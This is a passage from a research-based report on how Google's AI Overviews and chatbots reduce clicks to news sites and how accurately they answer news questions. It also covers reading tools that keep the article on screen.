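| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

People using Google clicked on search results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, and almost never opened the pages it cited. But even without a summary, they clicked a result only 15% of the time. Around two-thirds of all searches ended with people browsing elsewhere on Google or leaving without following a result. Searching without opening anything was common well before these summaries, partly because people often look for a fact, such as a phone number, that the results page already shows.

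The comparison does not isolate the effect of the summaries because Google doesn't add them at random. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 60% of searches beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why". Someone who asks how old a senator is may need only a number and might not have clicked a link even without a summary, whereas someone who types the name of a newspaper intends to visit it.

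Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyze the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and try to adjust for this. Their statistical model accounts for each search's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. Summaries were still linked to fewer clicks, though the link was weaker for longer searches.

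The model's published coefficients imply that a summary raised the odds of ending the session by about 80% for a search with both a noun and a verb. The increase was only about 30% if the search also began with a question word, as in "Why did the court block the rent control question." People who ask questions seem to be more likely to stop after seeing the results page even without a summary, so a summary has less room to change what they do.

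Chapekis and colleagues make no claim about cause, since two searches of the same length and form can still have different purposes. The records also have a timing problem, because Google's summaries come and go, and some searches that produced one in April may not have done so in March. This would tend to make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was.

News websites made up only 5% of the sources cited in the summaries, the same share as in ordinary results.

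### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested for cause and effect by randomly assigning who would see the summaries. They had 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer install a Chrome extension. For 396 people, the extension only recorded what they did. For another 374, it also removed any AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 used a different version of Google. Each person took part for two weeks in January or February 2026.

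The extension detected when Google had a summary to show, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. In the latest version of the results, as described by the marketing news site PPC Land, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the summary was hidden and 0.37 when it appeared, a fall of 39.8%. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54% to 73%. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

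This isolates the effect of the summaries on clicks and is the strongest evidence of displacement in this section. It also suggests that Pew's comparison was roughly accurate, despite its weaknesses.

The 39.8% figure applies only to searches that produce a summary, about 41% of the total. Across all searches, according to an earlier draft of the paper, people made 0.64 clicks per search with summaries hidden and 0.52 with them shown, about 19% fewer. The 19% figure is the better measure of how much traffic websites lose overall.

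Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. When they appeared further down, hiding them made no difference to clicks. Agarwal and Sen do not conclude that moving a summary down the page would restore the lost clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower for searches where people were going to click anyway. They would have to vary the position at random to find out.

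The experiment covered all kinds of searches and has no separate result for news. Informational searches, such as looking up how something works, made up 71% of the total and showed a clear effect. The estimates for people trying to reach a particular site or buy something were too uncertain to show one. Google also leaves summaries off many searches about breaking stories. The results are therefore weak evidence about searches made on the day of the rent control ruling, but more relevant to someone who looks up the background a month later.

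The experiment also didn't measure what anyone learned. People rated the quality of the information they found, and how easily they found it, about the same with or without the summaries. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that the summaries divert traffic without improving the experience of searching. But over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure, and people who don't notice a change are unlikely to report that it made searching better or worse. A short test on what they had looked up would have shown whether those who clicked more also understood more.

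### Google's case for fewer, better clicks

Google disputes that its summaries harm publishers. It said the Pew analysis used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. Liz Reid, then in charge of product for Google Search, had also described the clicks that follow an AI Overview as "higher-quality", because those visitors supposedly stay longer. On this view, a summary mostly removes visits in which someone sees that the page isn't what they wanted and leaves.

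Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw the summaries and people who didn't in how long they spent on the pages they opened, or in how often they left within seconds. If hiding the summaries had mainly brought back worthless visits, the average visit should have been shorter. For example, if the extra visits, about 40% of the total in the group without summaries, had lasted half as long as the others, the average would have been 20% lower. Time on a page is a rough measure, since a reader may leave a page open without reading it, but these results don't support the idea that the summaries mainly removed worthless visits.

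Google also argues that the summaries make searching easier, which could lead people to search more and visit more sites in total. Over the two weeks, people who saw the summaries made about 5 more searches than those who didn't, out of roughly 98. The uncertainty range is about 12 fewer to 22 more, so an increase is possible. Any increase did not make up for the lost clicks, though. On searches where Google had a summary available, people who saw it made about 16 clicks over the two weeks, compared with about 23 or 24 for those who didn't. A longer experiment might find that people search more as they get used to the summaries.

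The history of Google News also gives Google's argument some support. Publishers once made similar complaints about the service, which collected their headlines on one page. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites earlier research finding that visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain. The headlines had been helping people find articles. A summary that explains the story, however, may satisfy the curiosity that a headline can raise. Links inside the summaries do not seem to make up for this, since Agarwal and Sen found that they accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

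### Wikipedia in three languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied the same summaries, Google's AI Overviews, by counting visits to Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after 2024. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while most visits to the German and French editions come from Europe. If the summaries reduce visits, English articles should have lost more readers than the German and French versions of the same articles.

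The summaries reduced visits, but by much less than the English figures alone suggest. The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. But visits to the matching German articles also fell, by 10.8%, from 624 to 557, without any summaries. English traffic ended 5.45% lower than it would have if it had fallen at the German rate, and this is the effect that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report. The comparison with French gives 4.82%.

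The fall on German Wikipedia was about two-thirds as large as the fall on English Wikipedia, which suggests that the summaries did not cause all of the English fall.

This is a natural experiment, which means the researchers used a change they did not control. It isolates the effect of the summaries only if nothing else affected English and German readers differently in 2024. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did, for instance, ChatGPT would account for some of the 5%. Random assignment rules out such explanations.

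The effect is far smaller than in the browser experiment, but the two results measure different things. The Wikipedia figure averages over readers outside the United States, people using other search engines, and the many searches that produced no summary. If only American readers were affected, a 5.45% fall overall would mean about 14% fewer visits from them. The true drop among American readers is probably smaller, because Google extended the feature to other countries during the year. Wikipedia may also lose less than other sites because the summaries cite it often. Neither result is specific to news publishers.

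### The one-third fall in visits from Google

Visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat, published by the Reuters Institute. Publishers expect to lose another 43% of their search traffic over the next three years.

These figures measure how many visits publishers have lost but do not isolate the effect of AI, because they have no comparison group like German Wikipedia. The starting point also coincides with the US presidential election of November 2024, when Americans probably searched for news much more than they did a year later. That could explain part of the fall, particularly in the United States.

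The 19% fall across all searches in the browser experiment gives some idea of how much the summaries could have contributed to the 38% fall. Many Americans were already seeing the summaries in November 2024, so part of this loss came before Chartbeat's starting point. The summaries alone can't explain a 38% fall unless publishers lose far more than other websites. Google also often leaves summaries off the breaking stories that newspapers depend on.

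Other changes could explain the rest. Some people now ask ChatGPT instead of Google, which the experiment could not detect because it looked only at what happened after a Google search. Google also changes which pages it recommends. Visits to Reach, a large British newspaper group, from Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles and videos, fell by 46% in the second half of 2025. Reach's chief executive blamed Google's preference for videos and posts by ordinary users. Discover is separate from search, but the drop suggests that a publisher's traffic from Google can fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with summaries.

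Marketing companies have published still larger estimates. Seer Interactive analysed data from 42 organisations and found that, on searches with AI Overviews, the click rate fell by 61% for ordinary results and 68% for advertisements between June 2024 and September 2025, PPC Land reports. In the randomised experiment, the summaries had no detectable effect on clicks on advertisements, so something else probably reduced those clicks in Seer's data. It may have reduced clicks on ordinary results too.

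### When there is no search page

These findings concern summaries that appear above a list of links. People who ask ChatGPT about the news don't see such a list, so they may visit even fewer articles. The evidence suggests they do, but it is weaker than the evidence on summaries above links.

The third group in the browser experiment is the closest substitute for chatbot users. When these people searched Google, the extension sent them to AI Mode, where they could converse with Google's Gemini model. Agarwal and Sen counted 0.36 clicks to outside websites per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search in the group that used Google as normal. The low number is more striking because they counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

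But many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension. Those who stayed may have been the most content with an AI answer, and might have clicked less on an ordinary results page too. Even they rated their satisfaction with Google more than a point lower on a five-point scale than the group with normal search did. The extension forced AI Mode on them for every search, including searches for a website they already had in mind, whereas people who open ChatGPT have chosen it for a particular question.

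Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe two earlier studies of what people did after choosing to use chatbots. In one, people who adopted a chatbot then did less traditional searching and visited fewer small websites. In the other, popular new Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers after ChatGPT's launch than articles that did not resemble them. Both results suggest that chatbots replace some reading, but neither concerns news articles.

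## What readers miss when they do not open the source

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Whether the rest over-rely on ChatGPT depends on how good its answers are. The experiments described so far mostly measured what readers did or learned. In an audit, researchers instead ask chatbots questions and check the answers. Audits can show how often a reader would be misled by believing the chatbot, but not how many readers believe it.

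### Six chatbots and the day's news

The BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues ran for 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC services: one in English for the United States and Canada, one in French for Africa, and others in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Each question was about a detail from one article, and some of the four wrong options were close to the correct answer. Six chatbots answered the questions with web search turned on, and a program scored their choices.

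The researchers also asked four of the chatbots questions containing a false premise. The table shows the percentages of correct answers and how often each chatbot pointed out the false premise.

| Chatbot | All services | Hindi service | False-premise questions | False premise pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 70 | 59 |
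| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | about 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 82.0 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | not tested | not tested |

Four of the six systems answered more than 90% of the ordinary questions correctly, often within hours of the BBC publishing the story. In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on a comparable test drawn from weekly news quizzes.

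The five answer options helped, though. With web search switched off, the chatbots still got between 51% and 61% of the US and Canada questions right, when blind guessing would give 20%. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions both with options and without them, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% without.

But not all of the remaining 29% would mislead a reader. The researchers counted "I could not find" as a wrong answer, though a reader who gets that reply knows she has to look elsewhere. They don't report how many wrong answers were of this kind. In the main test, 137 of the 1,497 errors were formatting errors. For example, when asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence agency, GPT-5 chose the letter for the Ministry of External Affairs but then explained correctly that the agency belongs to the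 Cabinet Secretariat, so a person reading the explanation would have learned the right answer.

### A councillor's wait for news

One of the published errors shows what a reader can lose. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the BBC described how a town councillor, Chris Norbury, waited to hear whether his wife was safe. The question was when he found out. According to the BBC, he heard nothing until after 17:00, three and a half hours after the lockdown began.

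Gemini 3 Pro gave 15:30 as the time when Norbury knew his wife was safe. It had found that the shooting started at 13:20 and that people stayed in lockdown for "more than two hours" before police evacuated them, and it added the two together. The published part of its reasoning does not mention anyone contacting him.

The answer came with four links, including Wikipedia's page on the shooting and an article in Time, but none to the BBC. Someone who followed them could have learned a lot about the shooting without discovering the mistake, which one sentence in the BBC's article would have corrected.

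Hardly anyone would make a decision based on when Norbury heard from his wife, but a similar deduction could matter to the tenant in Springfield. If she asked when a new rent control petition could reach the ballot, a chatbot might work out a date from the usual timetable and present it as something the campaign had announced.

### Questions with a mistake in them

People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues tested four chatbots on English news questions after changing one detail in each to create a false premise. They added a sixth answer option, such as "insufficient information to answer". The chatbots scored between 19% and 70% on these questions, compared with between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days.

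One example was based on a story about the death of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson at 84. The altered question replaced him with his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 answered Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., which is correct for the son, who is alive. A reader who had confused the two men would still have believed the son was dead, but the headline of almost any article about the death would have corrected the mistake.

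Pointing out a mistake and choosing the right option were different abilities. Claude pointed out 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. Grok pointed out 59% and chose the right option 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that Grok's searches often recovered the facts even when it had not detected the mistake. Grok might also have failed to find a match for the other options, since the right choice in the published examples was "none of these" or "not enough information". A warning that the question is wrong is probably more useful to a reader than a correct multiple-choice answer.

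Every question in this test contained an error that the researchers had planted, so the 19% does not estimate how often GPT-5 misleads ordinary users. If one in 20 real questions contained such an error, GPT-5's accuracy of 88% on the ordinary English questions would fall to about 85%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it is probably higher among people who have only half heard a story, and they have good reason to ask a chatbot about it.

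### Where the links lead

The chatbots' average accuracy was 79% for Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five services. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, and the chatbots were less accurate on these in every language, but a gap remained when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, so people asking in India might get more Hindi sources and better answers.

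One Hindi question was about the share of the world's merchant mariners who are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%. GPT-5's answer was about 10%, with a link to a website called Sagar Sandesh. English-language shipping reports give figures of 10% to 12%, so a reader who checked would probably have found support for the answer. The 7% and 10% figures could both be right if they cover different years or jobs. In this audit, an "error" is an answer that disagrees with the BBC's article. Such an answer is usually wrong, but not always.

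The chatbots gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of answers, but the links rarely led to the reporting behind the question. Grok cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2%, and Claude and GPT-4o mini never. Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides where they go, so its sources are harder to count. The BBC tells AI companies not to collect its pages, so a company that respects this will rarely cite it. Claude still got 90% of the questions right without citing the BBC, because other outlets often carried the same facts.

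How often a chatbot gave links was also a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 gave links in 98% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them least often and came third. Yet some of the 20 people interviewed by Northwestern University researchers said they looked for names such as CNN among the citations and trusted the answer because they trusted CNN, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026).

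### The audits of 2025

Earlier audits found much higher rates of problems, partly because they looked for different things. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across the 1,600 queries, the tools seldom indicated that they couldn't find an article. Several gave made-up links or cited copies on other sites, and even publishers with licensing deals were not always cited accurately. The test measured whether a tool could trace a text to its source, so a tool could fail it and still summarize the news well.

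In February 2025, the BBC published an audit that found significant issues in 51% of chatbot answers about its content. Suzgun and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to a later, larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

The EBU published that study in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. An answer can be entirely true and still credit the wrong newspaper,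 so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false.

Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini's main weakness was sourcing, which may be why two later Gemini models did so well four months afterwards in a test by Suzgun and colleagues that scored only whether answers were right.

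The EBU found some improvement on the BBC's earlier results, but the drop from 51% to 45% is a poor measure of it because the two studies covered different countries and languages. The EBU does not appear to have repeated its study in 2026, so there is no directly comparable figure for newer models. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun its own series of audits with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

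In a more recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of them. Summaries were rare for politics (7.5%) but common for searches that began with "why" (73%). The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that the summary cited. The cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims, mostly because they did not mention them. A cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7% of all claims checked.

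That 11% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The researchers could not read cited posts on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those posts supported every doubtful claim they could have, the figure would be about 5%. Some weather forecasts also changed between the summary and the check. Still, a typical summary contained about a dozen claims, and 58% of summaries had at least one that the cited pages did not support. About half the searches were about sport, so the average is a poor guide to political news, where the cited pages supported 94% of claims.

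### Thin answers and missing local papers

An answer can pass all of these checks and still leave out what the reader most needs. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, who studies AI and local news, looked at Google's summaries for news deserts, places with little or no local reporting. A search about crime in such a county returned a shorter, less specific summary that relied on large databases, Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026. The numbers may well have been right, but readers can't learn from a database why burglaries rose, for example, or whether residents believe the police figures.

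When nobody has written an article on a subject, a chatbot's summary does not displace one. A reader in a news desert may gain from getting any answer at all, but she might not realise that it is short because there was no reporting to draw on.

Where local papers do exist, chatbots may not use them. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, October 2026) describes a test by Searchable, a firm that specialises in how visible companies are in AI answers. Searchable asked five AI services 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. It used 30,000 prompts in total, which implies that it asked each service every question three times. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local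 title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most.

These figures need some care because Press Gazette, the trade publication that ran the story, also reports that ChatGPT cited local papers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%, without saying what the percentages are of. They can't be shares of the same total as the 0.9%. The 81.3% and 0.9% might cover only questions about council business, for which a council's website is the obvious source. Searchable's business also depends on companies worrying about their place in AI answers.

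Publishers may have caused part of the problem. Jasvinder Sadana (2026) checked 24 local and regional papers in Norway and found that 22 block the crawler that collects pages for ChatGPT's search, while council websites almost always allow it (*KI-søket finner kommunens meldinger, men ikke lokalavisens* ["AI search finds the council's notices but not the local paper's"], an opinion piece). If British papers do the same, ChatGPT could not cite them even if it gave priority to local reporting. Licensing deals may also affect which outlets it cites. When a writer for the journalism institute Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT's new search tool what was happening in three Florida cities, it linked to national titles and property blogs instead of the state's largest newspapers. Most of the links went to publishers that had deals with OpenAI.

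Readers who do not open a source may not notice that it only imitates a news outlet. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives, and about half of the answers cited websites made to look like local news. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. A reader who looked around the site would probably have become suspicious, while one who saw only its name in a list of links would have had more reason to trust the answer.

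### Closer to the document, further from the reporting

A chatbot that answers from a council's website takes the reader closer to the primary source in the lawyer's or historian's sense, because the council's minutes or planning notice is the underlying document. Someone who wants to know when a road will reopen, for example, is better off with the council's page than with a newspaper's summary of it.

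A council's notice can leave out important context when the council is a party to the story. Suppose a council votes to close a library. Its notice will give the date and the official reason. A reporter might add that the council had promised two years earlier to keep the library open, and that the nearest alternative is a long bus ride away. A chatbot can summarise the notice accurately and still give the reader only the council's side. The same problem applies to crime. A police force is unlikely to be the best source on its own mistakes, yet police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers to questions about crime in Searchable's test.

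The UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* gives some idea of what readers would miss without local papers. Journalists and council officials described papers that had drawn attention to potholes and fly-tipping, and occasionally to larger issues such as the local causes of homelessness. A slight majority of the officials said that papers could make them aware of new issues. One said that a newspaper had warned the council about false information that would otherwise have caused a riot. The council could not have published any of this on its own website, because it didn't know about it yet.

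The chatbot user usually reads only a summary of the underlying document. A reader who opened the planning notice might spot a detail that the council didn't want to publicize. A user who goes from the newspaper to a summary of the official page can therefore lose the reporter's scrutiny without seeing the evidence herself.

### Articles make mistakes too

Some of the chatbots' errors in the BBC test may be the BBC's own. One BBC article said that the TV drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers over its run. Grok averaged the ratings for each season, got 4.95 million and answered five million, which the researchers marked wrong. In the ratings Grok found, only the first two of the six seasons had more than six million viewers. Another BBC article gave the audience for Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show as 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, but the ratings it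 quoted were about 125 million for the game and 128.2 million for the show. If those ratings are right, both the BBC and the chatbot were wrong.

AI may also have written part of the original article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 1,500 newspapers and, as Suzgun and colleagues describe it, found that AI had written some or all of about 9% of new articles. The study also found that local papers used AI more than national ones. AI-written text isn't necessarily inaccurate, but a reader who opens the source to find a human account might not get one.

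Articles also have a slant, if only in what they put first. The Daily Hampshire Gazette opened its story on the rent control ruling with tenants' anger, and a reporter who had spent the day with landlords might have opened with their relief. Participants in the Northwestern interviews described AI as less biased than news publishers. That is only their impression, and a chatbot's choice of sources can also slant its answer, as the council websites show. But a chatbot that draws on several reports could in principle give a more balanced account than any one of them.

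The fair comparison for a chatbot's answer is whatever the reader would otherwise have read. The BBC test does not make this comparison. Suzgun and colleagues had no human readers answer the same questions, because they could not organise this in time. Anyone who had read the BBC's article would have scored close to 100% anyway, since the article supplied the answers. The BBC and the EBU audited chatbots but did not judge news articles in the same way, so their audits can't show whether 45% is better or worse than journalism would do. The Tow Center compared chatbots with Google, but its researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so Google was certain to find it.

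Three audits from 2026 compare AI with ordinary search. In one, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise.

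The false premises here were of a different kind from the one about Jesse Jackson Jr., which may be why the results look opposite. Journalists and fact-checkers write about well-known propaganda, so a search will often find a page that refutes it. Nobody had published a correction of the mix-up that Suzgun and colleagues had just invented. Chatbots may therefore protect people better against famous falsehoods than against their own memory errors.

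Xu and colleagues compared the sources behind Google's summaries with the search results on the same page, using a published scale that rates news sites' credibility from 0 to 1. The summaries' sources averaged 0.73 and the full page of results 0.61, partly because half of the results led to social media and similar sites. But people tend to click near the top, and the first result averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the summaries' sources on the same searches. On average, then, a reader who relies on the summary gets slightly less credible sources than one who opens the first link, but more credible sources than one who browses further down the page. These scores measure the credibility of the sources, not whether the summaries reported them correctly.

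Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, asked four language models and three search engines about 1,901 events in nine countries. For searches made from within a country in its own language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets in the search results were domestic. The share was between 3.6 and 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models. The models were already old when the study appeared, and the events dated from spring 2025. The results still show that language models account for only part of the lack of local reporting, because most of the outlets that the search engines returned were also foreign. In Peru, choosing Google over another search engine changed the domestic share by more than 20 percentage points.

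None of the three compares a chatbot's answer with the single news article that a reader skips when she asks a chatbot about a story. A fair test would have to take its questions from the document the article reports on. For example, researchers could write 20 questions from the Massachusetts court's ruling, then count how many a chatbot answered correctly and how many a reader could answer from one newspaper's report. This method would count the report's omissions against it, such as the exemption for educational housing, and would no longer mark the chatbot wrong for disagreeing with the newspaper.

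## Reading tools that keep the article on the screen

A reader who has the article in front of her can catch a chatbot's mistake or omission if she looks at the text. Some researchers have therefore tried putting AI help inside the article, so that using it involves looking at the page. Three prototypes take this approach. People mostly liked them, and wrote better about the news with one of them. There is much less evidence that any of the tools made people read the text more closely.

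### A summary built from how someone read

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe Marvista, a browser extension that helps people before, during and after reading an online article. If the tenant in Springfield opens a long report on the rent control ruling, she can enter how many minutes she has, and Marvista highlights the sentences that best sum up the article in that time. Or she can pick from a list of questions that the article answers, and it highlights the answers. In both cases, the rest of the text stays visible.

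Marvista has a "focus mode" that dims everything except one paragraph, and the reader moves through the article with the arrow keys. She can highlight sentences, take notes, or press a button to get a question about the paragraph. Marvista does not show the answer, so she has to work it out.

When a reader clicks "Finish", Marvista shows an AI summary. She can then request a version that reflects her reading. Marvista calculates how long she spent per word on each paragraph and gives the slower ones more weight, from 0.6 for a paragraph she never opened to 1.4 for the one she dwelt on most. It can also add her notes and highlights to the text it summarises. Hovering over a summary sentence shows her which paragraph or note it most resembles.

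If the tenant lingers over the religious exemption and skips the paragraph on what the campaign will do next, a summary personalised this way will probably play down the part she missed. That makes it more useful for showing what interested her than for checking what she understood. The timing is also crude, since a paragraph gains weight if she leaves it open while she answers the door. Chen and colleagues suggest tracking readers' eyes instead, and *GazeSummary* (2026) describes a tool that does this for academic papers.

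Seventeen university students tried Marvista for about 25 minutes each on science and technology articles of their choice, then gave interviews. The study had no comparison group and no comprehension test. Eight participants noticed output that seemed inaccurate, usually because it included trivial details and missed what they thought was important. Marvista's summariser predates ChatGPT, so a current model would probably do better.

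Six participants saw the AI summary as an alternative to reading the whole article thoroughly. Five, including one of those six, said they would compare it with their own understanding. The summary could therefore displace reading or enrich it. Another participant feared that Marvista might make a developing reader "lazy or dependent on it for finding the important parts of an article".

### Ten readers and a test for over-reliance

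Chen and colleagues followed up on this concern with an experiment. Five people from the first study volunteered to use Marvista again, and five new people read the same articles on the ordinary website. All ten were engineering graduate students. They read three articles about diet, wrote a short summary of each, and finished with a personal review of the topic. Marvista users had to write their own summary before they could see the AI's.

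The researchers reasoned that people who relied on Marvista would write summaries like the AI's and reviews like one another's. They used software to score similarity in two ways, by shared words and by meaning. Across three articles, only one of the six comparisons with the AI summaries showed a significant difference between Marvista users and the others. On the second article, the word-overlap score was 0.34 for Marvista users and 0.21 for the others.

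Marvista users also wrote personal reviews that were more similar to one another than the other group's were, with an average overlap of 0.28 versus 0.24 and an average similarity in meaning of 0.12 versus 0.08. This could be because they all had access to the same AI summaries while writing, but their reviews were not significantly closer to those summaries than the other group's. Chen and colleagues call the evidence of over-reliance inconclusive.

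Even the result for the reviews is weaker than its p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 suggest. Five people's reviews form only ten pairs, and each person appears in four of them, so one unusual writer could account for much of the difference. The published statistics match a test that treats the ten pairs as independent and checks for a difference in only one direction. Testing in both directions would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.09.

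Similar writing among readers is also a poor sign of over-reliance, because what they agree on may be correct. A better test would be to plant a mistake in the AI summary and count how many readers repeat it after reading an accurate article.

### Other readers' comments beside a post

*CoNewsReader* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for news that individuals post on social media. Before designing it, the researchers interviewed 12 students, and 11 complained that such posts said little about the event itself. The tool uses a language model, Mistral 7B, to fill this gap with material from the comments.

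The reader sees the post and its comments much as they appeared on Twitter. A panel lists key points from the post and from comments that add context, and clicking a point shows the comments it is based on. The reader can also filter the comments by attitude or by type, such as analysis or scepticism, and leave out jokes, insults and advertisements. Choosing a keyword brings up questions based on the more sceptical comments. One user, reading about a gym that let transgender people choose their locker room, saw a question about how to keep everyone safe and comfortable and began to consider alternatives such as an extra room.

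The main experiment involved 24 students at a Chinese university, all reading in English as a second language. Each student read two posts with CoNewsReader and two on a copy of the page without the new features. They had eight minutes to read each post, then four minutes to write down what they had understood and any critical thoughts, without looking back at the page. Two researchers scored the writing without knowing which version the student had used. The students separately rated their own work and experience.

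| Measure | Who scored it | CoNewsReader | Ordinary page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the news (out of 5) | Researchers | 3.44 | 2.81 |
| Consistency of the account (out of 5) | Researchers | 3.70 | 2.97 |
| Critical writing: focus (out of 5) | Researchers | 3.46 | 2.97 |
| Critical writing: range of perspectives (out of 5) | Researchers | 3.48 | 2.94 |
| Critical writing: logic (out of 5) | Researchers | 3.58 | 2.98 |
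| Critical writing: support for views (out of 5) | Researchers | 3.28 | 2.90 |
| Confidence in own writing (out of 7) | Students | 5.08 | 4.17 |
| Perceived quality of own writing (out of 7) | Students | 5.17 | 4.13 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | Students | 4.38 | 5.42 |

All the differences are statistically significant. The first six matter most because they don't depend on how the students felt about the tool. Yuan and colleagues write that Marvista had already been shown to improve comprehension, but Chen and colleagues did not measure comprehension in their study of Marvista and left it for later work. CoNewsReader therefore has better evidence than Marvista.

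It is less clear what the students gained. They had to write an account of the news and some critical thoughts about it, just after CoNewsReader had shown them key points and critical questions. A student who remembered these and wrote them down would have scored well without thinking much about the post. The lower mental demand is consistent with this, but it could also have come from not having to read hundreds of pointless comments. Yuan and colleagues did not trace the students' ideas back to the post, the comments or the AI, which the researchers in Virginia had done in their study of Copilot.

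The key points were also imperfect, and two experienced social media readers rated their trustworthiness 3.75 out of 5 on average. In separate interviews with eight people who seldom read comments, three said they had sometimes suspected that the AI's text was wrong. They were comfortable using it anyway because they could check it against the original comments.

Checking a key point this way takes the reader to another user's comment, which may itself be false. She might get a fuller account of the event without ever seeing a journalist's report of it.

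### Notes anchored to a passage

Joshi and Vogel designed margin notes that work like comments in a shared document. The reader selects a passage, and an AI note about it appears alongside. They ran three experiments, each varying a different part of the design. Participants read non-fiction texts of about 500 words, not news, and took a six-question test on each one two hours later.

The first study compared margin notes with a chat panel beside the text. The 26 participants typed their own questions with both. The researchers found no significant differences in comprehension, reading time or workload, but 17 participants ranked the margin notes first. Selecting a passage made it easier to ask about. One participant, for example, selected a passage about the material used in wagon wheels and asked what impact "this" had on the world.

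In the second experiment, 30 people received AI summaries of parts of the text. They either pressed a button and let the AI choose three passages, or chose the passages themselves. Choosing took longer (a median of 3.4 minutes against 2.8) and felt like more effort (35 against 14 on a 100-point scale), but people felt much more strongly that the notes were their own (50 against 7). Comprehension did not differ significantly, and 23 of the 30 preferred to choose.

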